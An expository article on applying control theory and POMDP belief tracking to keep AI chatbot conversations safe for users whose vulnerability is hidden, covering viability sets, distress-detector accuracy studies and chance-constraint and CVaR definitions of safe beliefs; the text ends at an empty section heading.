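# Defining safe sets over uncertain user states in AI dialogue

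## What a safe set is, and why a hidden user state complicates it

Whether a chatbot's reply is safe can depend on who reads it. A meal plan of 1,200 calories a day is ordinary advice for many adults who want to lose weight, but dangerous for someone recovering from anorexia. Both may ask for it in the same words, so the chatbot has to infer which kind of user is asking.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, 2025) measured how much missing facts about the user affect safety ratings. Evaluators rated health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a seven-point scale. Replies that scored 5 ("safe") from evaluators who knew nothing about the user scored only 3 ("somewhat unsafe") from those who knew the circumstances of highly vulnerable users. Having users disclose a realistic amount about themselves in their prompts did not close the gap. The study is exploratory and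 its models are no longer the newest, but the gap comes from what the evaluators knew about the user, and a better model can lack the same facts.

A hidden user state is a fact about the user that matters for safety and that the chatbot can only infer. Typical examples are age, distress and emotional dependence on the chatbot. One way to reason about these states comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and power grids. Control engineers keep a system safe by choosing a set of states that it need never leave, then choosing actions that keep it there. Applying this method to dialogue means defining the set over the chatbot's beliefs about the user, because it can't observe the user's state directly.

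Researchers also look to control theory because harm in conversation often builds up. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue that most existing safeguards judge one output at a time, while the damage in therapy, teaching or care tends to come from drift over many turns, each acceptable when read alone. They propose treating a deployed chatbot as a constrained dynamical system, and have tried a version of this in small talk, in-home autism therapy and calming conflicts in schools. They do not claim formal guarantees, and they give uncertainty in estimating the state as part of the reason.

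### States, failures and the sets between them

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) uses the example of a car driving fast towards a traffic jam, which helps explain the basic terms. The *state* is what one needs to know now to work out what can happen next. Here, it consists of the distance d to the last stationary car and the moving car's speed v. An *action* is something the controller can choose, such as braking or accelerating. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing the action in each state. The *failure set* contains the states that must never occur, which here are those in which the car reaches the queue while still moving.

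A car can be outside the failure set now and still be unable to avoid entering it. Suppose it is travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at a constant 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its braking rate, so it needs 75 metres to stop. If the queue is 60 metres ahead, the car won't reach it for at least two seconds, but no policy can prevent a collision. Even full braking from this point only reduces the impact speed to about 13 metres per second.

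The *viable set* is all the states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. For this car, it contains every combination of distance and speed with d ≥ v²/12. An *invariant set* is one that the system, once inside, never leaves under a given policy, so it depends heavily on the policy. Under full braking, the whole viable set is invariant. A driver who never brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared needs 150 metres at the same speed, so the invariant set for that policy is smaller. If the driver holds a constant speed, only a stationary car is safe forever.

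A *safe set* is the region in which the designer requires the system to stay, but this requirement may be impossible to meet. For example, "Keep at least ten metres from the queue" allows the doomed car at 60 metres, even though no action can stop that car from breaking the rule later. For the controller to be able to meet the requirement, the safe set must exclude the failure set, and every state in it must offer some action that keeps the system inside. The viable set is the largest set with both properties. A designer may choose a smaller one, but it will forbid some actions that would have done no harm, a drawback called conservatism.

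Jean-Pierre Aubin built a general theory around these ideas. In *Viability and Capturability*, Aubin (2011) distinguishes two sets of starting points. The viability kernel (Aubin's name for the viable set) contains those from which at least one possible course of events stays within the constraints. The invariance kernel contains those from which every possible course does. The first condition is enough when somebody can choose the course, but the second is needed when the variation comes from a disturbance outside anyone's control. A conversation has both kinds of variation, because the system chooses the reply and the user chooses how to respond. The natural requirement is therefore a mixture of the two conditions, in which some way of replying must avoid failure however the user reacts, within stated limits.

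Testing alone cannot show that a dialogue will stay safe for good. Aubin points out that a computer only ever produces a finite run, and good behaviour up to the last step implies nothing about the next one. Sets are useful because they turn this endless requirement into a local one. Aubin's *Viability Theory* (1991) gives a central theorem that is roughly as follows: under some technical conditions, a set is viable exactly when, at each of its points, at least one of the available directions of movement does not lead straight out of it. It is therefore enough to check one step from every point in the set, without following the system indefinitely.

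*A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) addressed the theory to economics and the social sciences, where, as in dialogue, nobody can write down a full predictive model. Optimal control, the better-known alternative, assigns a numerical penalty to each possible future and minimises it, which requires some information about what is coming. Viability theory only rules out futures that break a constraint. Inside the permitted region almost any control will do, and a change becomes necessary at the boundary, when the current course points outward. Safety filters work on a similar principle, overriding a proposed action only when safety is at stake. By the end of the twentieth century, control engineers had their own large literature on the subject, and *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveyed it and its uses in analysing and designing controllers.

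### A bowl in the microwave

Bajcsy and Fisac pair their car example with a conversation. A child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot recommends taking a bowl and putting it in the microwave. Nothing is wrong with the sentence itself, and it has harmed no one when it is sent, but the child may pick a metal bowl. Adding one adjective, "microwave-safe", would have removed the danger, and corresponds to braking early in the car example.

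The parallel is good but not exact. The car at 60 metres is doomed whatever the driver does next, but the chatbot could still send a warning, which would work if the child read it before pressing the button. Whether the state is beyond rescue depends on whether the child comes back to the screen, which the chatbot also does not know.

The example is a thought experiment, but Bajcsy and Fisac tested a similar case on GPT-4, which was current when they wrote. They showed it a conversation in which a user whose parents were out got instructions for making popcorn in a covered bowl, and asked whether the user might have come to harm. GPT-4 answered that the bowl or plate might not be microwave-safe, that steam could not escape, and that four minutes might be too long. Bajcsy and Fisac call this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that a language model can recognise a hazard when asked about it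 afterwards. Using a safe set requires making the same judgement before giving the instructions.

In dialogue, the state must cover much more than distance and speed. Bajcsy and Fisac divide it into the state of the world (the bowls in the cupboard), the person's internal state (what the child knows and intends) and the AI's internal state, which is its running representation of the other two. The chatbot's replies and the user's actions can change all three. The failure set contains the combinations of world and personal states in which one of the person's critical needs goes unmet, for example through physical injury, financial ruin or psychological harm. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish these needs, which are constraints that must always hold, from values, which the system tries to do well on and may trade off against one another.

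The same paper lists four ways to decide which needs count. Designers can write rules that apply to everyone, or rely on a model's common sense about what hurts people. If a need is specific to one person, such as a severe allergy, the user can tell the system about it. Otherwise, the system can try to infer the need from the user's behavior, such as a bad reaction to a topic because of a trauma they have never mentioned. Only this last method requires the system to estimate the failure set itself.

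The designer also has to set limits on how the user might react. If the analysis allows any behaviour, no reply can stop a user who is determined to microwave metal, and the safe set shrinks towards nothing. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore let the designer rule out some behaviour, such as a person taking an action they understand to be harmful. That assumption is sensible for a cooking question, but for a user in a suicidal crisis it would exclude the danger that the analysis needs to address.

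*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) also models dialogue as a control system, but with the roles reversed. The user is the controller, the prompts are the control inputs, and the state is the text that the model has produced, which is convenient because anyone can read it. The researchers study which outputs a user can bring about at all, and find that this varies a good deal between models and tasks.

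### What changes when the state is hidden

When the state is visible, a controller can check it and choose an action that keeps it inside the safe set. A chatbot sees only the user's messages, so two users who have sent the same messages will get the same reply, or at least the same odds of each reply, however different their circumstances. It can therefore follow a rule like "be careful after messages like these", but not "be careful with distressed users".

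Knowing the viable set of the underlying states does not solve this problem. Suppose a user is in one of two conditions that need different replies, and the wrong reply does lasting harm. Both states are viable, because each has a reply that the system could safely give if it knew the user's condition. But if the condition is hidden and there is no time to find out, the system cannot guarantee safety, because neither reply is safe in both states.

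Bajcsy and Fisac respond by defining the failure set over the AI's own internal states. A chatbot that has made a racist remark may be unable to detect its effect on the reader, so they require the AI to avoid internal states in which it infers that a failure may have occurred. The system can check this requirement, but if its inference about the person is wrong, it can meet the requirement fully while the person comes to harm.

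To say exactly what such an internal state should contain, one needs a model of acting under uncertainty. The standard one is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot finding its way around an office building where many corridors look alike and the wheels sometimes slip. A POMDP has six parts:

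- a set S of states and a set A of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which scores each action in each state;
- a set Ω of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

For a chatbot, S is the set of possible user states, A is the set of possible replies, and Ω is the set of observations the system can draw from the next message. A safety analysis can leave out the reward and focus on how to avoid the failure set. "Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

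The observations do not have this property. "I'm fine" means something different after a chat about holiday plans than after an hour about a bereavement, so a system that reacts only to the latest message loses information. It should maintain a *belief*, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states given the conversation so far. The most probable state alone is not enough. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that a lost robot may do best to look for a landmark, and it can only make that choice if it tracks how uncertain it is about its location. Similarly, a one-in-five chance of distress may be a good reason to ask the user a question, even if the most probable state is that nothing is wrong. The POMDP needs no special category for such questions because any action can change the state, provide information, or do both.

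An example from the same paper shows how a belief changes with each move and observation. A robot is in a corridor of four cells. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into an end wall leaves the robot where it is. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the three non-goal cells, so its initial belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). After it moves east and does not see the goal, the belief becomes (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736), so the robot is probably at the eastern end, even though its observations have all been identical.

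Each new belief depended on the previous belief, the action and the observation, and on nothing else. Bayes' rule does the calculation. A correctly computed belief is what statisticians call a sufficient statistic: no further detail about past actions or observations would improve the estimate of the current state. So the belief can itself serve as a state, and it has dynamics of its own. Kaelbling and colleagues write them as

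τ(b, a, b′) = Σₒ Pr(b′ | b, a, o) · Pr(o | b, a),

where the first factor is 1 for the one belief that Bayes' rule gives after observation o, and 0 for every other. All the chance in the formula comes from which observation turns up. If a detector can only flag a message or not flag it, each reply leads to at most two possible next beliefs, and their probabilities are known in advance.

A safe set can now be defined over the system's beliefs about the user's hidden state, which are always available to it because it computes them. We can choose a region in the space of beliefs and check whether, for each belief in it, some reply keeps the next belief inside the region whichever observation arrives. The definitions of invariant and viable sets carry over with "belief" in place of "state".

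They carry over, but even two hidden states give a continuum of beliefs, one for every probability between 0 and 1, and three states give a triangle. The transition and observation probabilities also have to be right. Monahan's *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (1982) stresses that the decision maker in a POMDP knows every element of the process except the current state. One can often measure those elements for a corridor or a machine, but for a person in conversation they have to come from data on other people or from assumption. Kaelbling and colleagues note that an agent that scores its beliefs seems to earn rewards merely for believing that things are going well. They answer that the beliefs match the true frequencies as long as the model is correct. A chatbot with a wrong model could therefore stay inside its safe set by being too optimistic about its users.

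The idea of treating beliefs as states is older than the term POMDP. Monahan traces the study of control with incomplete information to Shiryaev and Dynkin, and the first explicit POMDP model to Drake. Åström was among those who then formulated the problem within stochastic control theory, in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), Smallwood and Sondik gave an algorithm for finding the best policy over a limited number of steps. They illustrated it with machine maintenance, where the operator has to judge the machine's condition from outputs only probabilistically related to it. This work aimed to maximise a payoff rather than keep a belief inside a set, but the same belief state can be used for both.

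### A user with three states

An invented example makes the definitions concrete. The user and all the numbers are made up, and describe no real population.

The user is steady, distressed or harmed, and "harmed" is permanent. The chatbot has two replies to choose from. An ordinary reply answers the message as it stands. A supportive reply slows down, asks how the user is and mentions where to find help. After each reply the user's state may change, with these probabilities per turn:

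| Present state | Reply | Steady next | Distressed next | Harmed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Steady | Supportive | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Distressed | Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Distressed | Supportive | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The user then writes another message, and a detector either flags it as a sign of distress or does not. It flags 80% of messages from distressed users and 10% of messages from steady ones, so one result is not enough to tell whether a user is distressed. For a user who has not come to harm, the belief can be written as a single number, p, the probability that the user is distressed.

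The failure set is the single state "harmed". Distress lies outside it, just as the car at 60 metres had not yet collided, but distress is not a doomed state, because a user can recover from it. The chance of recovery depends on the chatbot's reply. A user who starts out steady comes to harm after 50 turns on average if every reply is ordinary, and after 1,650 if every reply is supportive. On these figures alone, the chatbot should always be supportive, but the table doesn't include the burden on a steady user who wants a recipe or a line of code and is asked about their feelings at every turn.

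Harm is possible even with permanent support, because under either reply a steady user can become distressed and a distressed user can come to harm. Under a strict reading, the viable set contains only states from which some policy rules out failure. No policy does so for this user, so the viable set is empty. A safe set for such a user can guarantee only that the probability of harm stays below a tolerance, δ, over a stated number of turns.

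## Choosing the user states and estimating them from the conversation

The invented user had three states, and the designer knew the detector's error rates. For a real chatbot, the designer has to choose the states and then find out how much people's messages reveal about those states.

### Which facts about the user to model

A fact about the user is worth modelling if it changes which replies are safe. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists three areas of concern: mental health emergencies such as psychosis or mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. Age is also worth modelling, since some replies are safe for adults but not for children.

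The transition function T(s, a, s′) has to reflect the different ways these facts change over time. Age stays the same throughout a conversation, so T gives probability 1 to staying in the same state, whatever the chatbot replies. Mood drifts for reasons outside the conversation, such as a bad night's sleep or a phone call. If nothing else affects it, T depends on the current state but not on the reply. Distress and emotional dependence can change in response to the replies, so T depends on the reply as well, as in the running example.

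A chatbot can only discover a user's age and adapt to it, but it can make a distressed user better or worse. If a designer modelled distress as changing independently of the chatbot's replies, a helpful reply and a harmful one would have the same transition probabilities, and the analysis would provide no safety reason to prefer either.

Modelling every user attribute at once is impractical because each one multiplies the number of possible states. Two age bands, three levels of distress and five stages of dependence make 30 combinations, and a belief over them contains 29 independent probabilities. The designer also needs labelled examples to estimate these probabilities, so people have to be able to agree on which state a user is in.

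Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*, described people seeking emotional support by the type of distorted thinking in their messages (catastrophising, for example), its intensity and the level of risk. Three experts labelled the same dialogues, and their agreement was 0.73 for type, 0.78 for intensity and 0.85 for risk, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained a policy for choosing counselling strategies, with a penalty for choosing anything but a safety strategy when the risk was high. The policy learned from the true labels, which a deployed chatbot would have to estimate. Zhong and colleagues do not claim a strict safety guarantee.

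### Actual harm and inferred harm

Bajcsy and Fisac call the states in which the person is harmed the *privileged failure set*, and the AI's internal states in which it assesses that harm may have occurred the *inferred failure set*. For a driver-assistance system, the two nearly match because its sensors register a collision. A chatbot can miss real harm or infer harm that hasn't occurred, since a user may come to harm and never mention it, or may joke about dying and be fine.

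Their safety theorem guarantees only that the AI's internal state will stay outside the inferred set, provided that the system starts from a state it can keep safe and the user behaves within the assumed limits. Extending this guarantee to the user requires a further premise, that the system's estimate never excludes the user's true condition. Suppose the internal state is a list of the conditions the user might be in, and the system treats any list that includes a harmed condition as a failure. Avoiding the inferred set then protects the user only as long as the true condition stays on the list.

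Such a list would be useless in most conversations because hardly any message rules out harm altogether, so the chatbot would count as failing from the first turn. Probabilities make the idea workable. In the running example, the inferred failure set could contain every belief in which the probability of "harmed" exceeds some tolerated level.

The designer must still decide what counts as a failure. Bajcsy and Fisac's four methods, already described, differ in whose need it is and whether anyone has stated it:

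| | Someone has stated the need | Nobody has stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | Factory rules | Common sense |
| Particular to one person | Direct feedback | Need reading |

Zhong and colleagues used a factory rule when they told annotators to put any sign of a tendency to self-harm in the highest risk class. Direct feedback can include corrections to a reply or a label marking it as harmful. Need reading is the riskiest for a safety analysis because the system has to estimate both the boundary of the failure set and which side of it the user is on, and a single wrong inference can make both estimates wrong.

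### How replies and user states affect each other

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) studied whether conversations with a chatbot intensify delusion-related language. They used simulated users, which avoided exposing vulnerable people to the experiment. They selected 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal, and matched them with people from forums on subjects like cooking and physics. GPT-5-nano imitated these users, based on five posts from each, in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5, a Llama model or a Qwen model.

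A classifier gave every message a DelusionScore between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that its language was delusion-related. For simulated users from the first group, the score rose by 0.018 to 0.021 per turn, depending on the chatbot. In the comparison group it fell by 0.012 to 0.014. Doubts about whether reality is real grew fastest, and the chatbots often joined in, for instance by mentioning that philosophers have proposed simulation theories.

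This rise does not by itself show that the chatbots were responsible, because a model imitating someone from a paranoia forum might have drifted the same way with any partner. The intervention experiment is better evidence. At each turn, the researchers scored the user's latest message and put the score into the chatbot's prompt. The score then fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. Only the information given to the chatbot had changed, so the difference must have come through its replies, at least within the simulation. The chatbots became more cautious and stopped elaborating on the users' premises.

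The same score guided the chatbot and measured the outcome, which could have inflated the result. To check this, two annotators judged whether delusion-related language was increasing in each of 100 conversations, and their labels matched the experimental condition 88% of the time. A larger concern is that real people might not respond as the simulated users did. Both speakers were language models and may have reinforced each other's patterns, and the score may partly track the topics of the original forums. Shimgekar and colleagues make no clinical claims.

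Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, examined real conversations, about 47,000 turns in all. Of their transcripts, 386 came from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks, and 145 from users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika who had donated them. They sorted each user message into one of five states: distress with an external cause, distress from within, seeking help, expressing a significant belief, or not vulnerable. Two thirds of the messages fell into the last group. They sorted replies into seven types:

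- setting a boundary, pushing back or referring the user elsewhere;
- expressing care;
- giving practical support, such as advice;
- asking a follow-up question;
- validating feelings;
- agreeing with a belief;
- anything else.

Gemini 3 Flash did the labelling. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 300 exchanges by hand, and Gemini's agreement with them was 0.70 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect. They agreed with each other at 0.66, so the model was about as consistent as a person. Counting overlaps with second-choice labels as agreement raised the figures to between 0.70 and 0.81. The team had tried finer categories for the user's state, but these lowered agreement. Gemini also missed about two thirds of the replies that set boundaries, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere, so these were more common than the results suggest.

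From these labels, Chu and colleagues estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply in each state. When users were distressed from within, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to offer practical support, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, while Character.AI had no dominant type of reply. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1's probability of asking these users a follow-up question fell by about 8 points a week, while its probability of setting a boundary, pushing back or referring them elsewhere rose by about 4 points a week. Pushback accounted for only 8% of that rise.

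The mix of user states did not shift detectably from week to week, so a change in the users is unlikely to explain the change in GPT-4.1. For the same reason, the audit is not evidence that the replies made anyone better or worse. A safety analysis needs to cover both how replies depend on the user's state, which the audit documents, and how the state depends on replies, which is the subject of the delusion-language experiment.

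The audit also found that the latest message is not enough to describe the conversation. A model predicted the type of the next reply correctly 5 to 18 percentage points more often when it was given the chatbot's previous reply as well as the user's present state.

### Turning messages into a belief

Suppose the user in the running example was steady at the last turn and received an ordinary reply. Before the next message arrives, the probability of distress is 0.05. Out of 1,000 such users, 50 are distressed and 950 are steady. The detector flags 80% of the distressed users' messages, which makes 40, and 10% of the steady users' messages, which makes 95. So only 40 of the 135 flagged messages come from distressed users. Bayes' rule does the same calculation for any starting probability p:

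after a flag, p′ = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)), which gives 0.30 when p = 0.05;

after an unflagged message, p′ = 0.2p / (0.2p + 0.9(1 − p)), which gives 0.012.

Odds make the strength of the evidence easier to see. A flag multiplies the odds of distress by 8 (0.8 / 0.1), while an unflagged message multiplies them by about 0.22 (0.2 / 0.9).

The chatbot then replies, and the user's state may change before the next message. The belief has to change with it:

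after an ordinary reply, p′ = (0.05(1 − p) + 0.80p) / (1 − 0.10p);

after a supportive reply, p′ = (0.02(1 − p) + 0.69p) / (1 − 0.01p).

The denominators leave out users who have just come to harm, so the system must track the probability of harm separately. From 0.30, p falls to 0.28 after an ordinary reply and to 0.22 after a supportive one. If the detector flags the next message too, p rises to 0.76 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The ordinary reply is worse mainly because harm is more likely on that turn, with a probability of about 0.03, compared with 0.003 after the supportive reply.

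Evidence that a user is steady also loses its effect quickly. An unflagged message lowers p to 0.012, but p returns to 0.06 after one more ordinary reply, because steady users can become distressed at any turn. For a fixed state such as age, the system would skip this adjustment for possible change and only accumulate evidence.

Some deployed chatbots already carry information of this kind from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's internal tests of risk that emerged across several conversations, its updates to ChatGPT improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes are text rather than probabilities,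 so one can't apply Bayes' rule to them. OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time, so old evidence about a changing state expires, which roughly imitates the transition step.

*Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) uses a POMDP to compute how likely the user is to be engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. It observes the user's face through a webcam, not their text. A neural network estimates seven basic emotions, which the system converts into evidence about the four states and combines with its previous probabilities. It then chooses whether to carry on as normal or to simplify, give an example, offer an analogy, summarise or acknowledge frustration. It can switch style between sentences within a reply.

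Aura chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σₛ b(s) · Q\*(s, a),

where b(s) is the belief in state s and Q\*(s, a) is the long-run value of action a if the state were s and the system could see it. This method is fast, but it gives an action no credit for the information it would bring. Aura would therefore never ask a question simply to find out how the user was doing, which is often what a cautious chatbot ought to do. It also has a reward for engagement in place of a failure set, so it has no safe set to stay in.

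Twenty people used Aura, GPT-4o and the unmodified Llama 3 model that Aura is built on to learn to distinguish commonly confused concepts. They averaged 73 seconds in conversation with Aura, 93 with GPT-4o and 100 with Llama. Their accuracy on new examples was about 90% with all three. They reported learning the most with Aura, but only its advantage over Llama was statistically significant, and a test across all three systems showed no significant difference. Reductions in frustration and confusion were not significant.

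The experiment did not include a version of Aura without the belief, so we can't tell how much the POMDP contributed. The POMDP's transition and observation probabilities came from almost 25,000 tutoring sessions generated by GPT-4o, so they are right for real learners only to the extent that real learners behave like the simulated ones. Facial expressions are also an uncertain guide to what people feel, as Schuchert and Holz acknowledge.

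### How accurately language models detect distress

Results from text vary widely with the model and the test. In *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on social media posts. GPT-4o-mini missed 32.5% of posts labelled "suicidal ideation" when it was only prompted, and 9.1% after fine-tuning. A conventional classifier designed for mental health text missed 2.0%, and combining it with the fine-tuned model reduced this to 1.9%. The labels came from the forum where a post appeared or from what its author said, not from a clinician, so the detectors may have succeeded partly by recognising how people write in a particular forum.

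*Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders*, a 2025 review of reviews, reports that three studies detected suicidal ideation with 87% to 95% accuracy. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when the condition is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, according to Cyber Daily, so a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate. Among weekly users, the company found explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% and possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07%. The Australian Psychological Society puts the second group at 560,000 people.

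Such base rates are the natural starting point for the belief. If the running example began at 0.0005 instead of 0.05, a flag would raise the probability of distress only to 0.004.

Bayes' rule needs two figures for the detector: its sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of other cases it flags). Three studies allow a comparison. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho et al., 2026) tested a detector on simulated conversations that psychologists had labelled for risk of harm to self or others. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff et al., 2026) used a language model to review real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, afterwards for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves et al., 2026) ran GPT-4o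 mini on what teenagers typed into their phones.

| Study | True cases in the sample | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areias and colleagues | 66% | 92% | 15% | 92% |
| Stamatis and colleagues | 1.0% | 100% (6 of 6) | 0.8% | 55% |
| Bloom and colleagues | 0.44% | 86% | under 2% | 36% |

The last column depends heavily on the first. If the detector in the simulated conversations kept its error rates but only 1% of conversations involved real risk, about 6% of its flags would be correct. The Ash reviewer did much better at that base rate because its false-alarm rate was low. However, its perfect sensitivity was measured on six cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. Employees of the companies that make the systems took part in both studies.

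In a later review of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that Ash's live safety classifier had missed. The conversational model had still given crisis resources in 77 of them.

Detecting risk somewhere in a conversation is also easier than detecting it at the right moment. Areias and colleagues found that sensitivity fell from 92% per conversation to 57% per turn, with a 4% false-alarm rate. Much of the gap comes from late detection, and part comes from disagreement among the psychologists. When more than one of them saw risk in a conversation, they all placed its start at the same turn in only 61% of cases. Updating a belief about the user after every message requires the per-turn figures. At those rates, an unflagged turn is weak evidence of safety, because it only about halves the odds that the user is at risk.

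Even a correct flag may not identify the user state that matters. For one group of teenagers, Bloom and colleagues had people read all 8,247 entries flagged by a list of suicide-related terms. Just over half were about suicide or self-harm. Of those, an estimated 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5% expressed the writer's own genuine, current suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The rest included worries about friends, insults and accounts of the past.

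Multiplying the odds at every message also assumes that, given the user's state, the detector's mistakes on different messages are independent, but a user's habits of speech often make them related. A teenager who habitually exaggerates will set off repeated false alarms. Stamatis and colleagues describe the opposite case, a user who had invented a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When this user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not respond. With the running example's detector, five unflagged messages in a row would divide the odds of distress by about 1,800, leaving aside any change of state between them. If all five went unflagged for the same reason, they should count for little more than one, and the error would carry over to any guarantee that relies on the resulting belief.

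A chatbot can also recognise a crisis but respond inadequately. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on crisis conversations against criteria written by clinicians. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one action the clinicians required, such as naming a particular crisis service. The best model did so in 15.9%.

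## Deciding which beliefs count as safe

After a flagged message, the chatbot in the running example puts the probability of distress at 0.30. The designer still has to decide whether that belief is safe. Research on safe control offers four main definitions of a safe belief. In the formulas below, F is the failure set, b(s) is the probability of state s under belief b, and δ is the designer's tolerance.

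### Allowing no chance of failure

The strictest definition counts a belief as safe only if

b(s) = 0 for every state s in F.

Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, judge a belief only by its *support*, the set of states with a probability above zero. They compute the supports from which some policy has no chance of entering a failure state and reaches a goal with probability 1. Two beliefs with the same support are therefore always classified the same way, even if the probability of distress is one in a million under one and 99% under the other.

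To use this definition, the designer needs to know which changes are possible but not how likely they are. In dialogue, the likelihoods are the hardest part of the model to obtain. The computation can be heavy because the number of supports grows exponentially with the number of states. The 30 combinations of age, distress and dependence in the earlier example have just over a billion possible supports, although the faster of the paper's two methods has handled models of that size.

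More seriously, almost no belief about a user would pass. In the running example, no policy can rule out harm after the second reply, so every belief from then on is unsafe. The detector is fallible, so Bayes' rule never brings the probability of harm back down to zero. The definition suits facts that software can check exactly, such as whether a parent has switched on an account's parental controls.

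### Limiting the probability of failure

A more practical definition tolerates a small probability of failure. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, require that

Σ b_t(s) ≤ δ, summing over the states s in F,

either at one chosen time t or at every time. Engineers call a limit of this kind a *chance constraint*. With δ = 0.01, a chatbot's belief is safe as long as it gives the harmed states a total probability of no more than 1%.

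With three user states, the possible beliefs form a triangle with one corner for each state, and the safe set is the part left after a straight line cuts off the "harmed" corner. With more states, the boundary is still flat. Any mixture of two safe beliefs is therefore also safe.

In *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019) describe a safe set of beliefs as {b : h(b) ≥ 0}. For the limit above, h(b) is δ minus the probability of failure. This form makes it easy to combine requirements. A designer who accepts a 1% probability of financial harm but only a 0.1% probability of physical harm can write one function for each and take the smaller of the two. The result is non-negative only when the belief meets both limits. Barrier functions also start from this form.

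A belief can meet the limit now but leave the chatbot no way to stay within it, as with the car 60 metres from the queue. Suppose the limit δ is 0.2%, the user has not yet come to harm, and the probability of distress is 30%. Even a supportive reply would then raise the probability of harm to 0.3%. After setting the limit, the designer therefore still has to find the beliefs from which the chatbot can keep to it.

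### Taking the severity of harm into account

A chance constraint gives the same verdict on a 1% chance of a wasted afternoon and a 1% chance of a hospital admission, if the designer counts both as failures. To separate them, the designer can give each state a loss, L, and limit the average loss in the worst cases. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. A belief is safe if

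CVaR_α(L) ≤ κ,

where κ is the largest average the designer accepts.

Suppose losses run from 0 to 100 and α is 5%. One user has a 1% chance of a loss of 10, and another has a 1% chance of a loss of 100. The average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes is 2 for the first user and 20 for the second, so only the first user is within a limit of 5.

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, propose CVaR for robots that must avoid obstacles, measuring loss as how far the robot strays outside the safe region. A chance constraint would not distinguish a rare, extreme collision from a rare, mild one. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, show that this is because a chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on plain value at risk, which marks where the worst cases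 begin but doesn't measure how bad they get. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) extends POMDPs to objectives and constraints based on CVaR and related measures, though computing exact policies can in theory require infinite memory.

Psychological harm, unlike distance, has no agreed unit. A designer would have to say how many times worse a suicide attempt is than a lost friendship, and which beliefs count as safe would depend on the answer. If there is only one kind of harm, with a loss of 1, CVaR is the probability of harm divided by α (as long as that probability is no greater than α). It would therefore add nothing to the running example.

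When there are several grades of harm, uncertainty about the situation can also raise CVaR. A 1% chance of a loss of 100 and a certain loss of 20 both have a CVaR of 20 at α = 5%. If the chatbot assigns each situation a probability of 50%, the CVaR is 28. It could therefore fail a limit of 20 that it would meet if either situation were certain.

### Allowing for several models of the user

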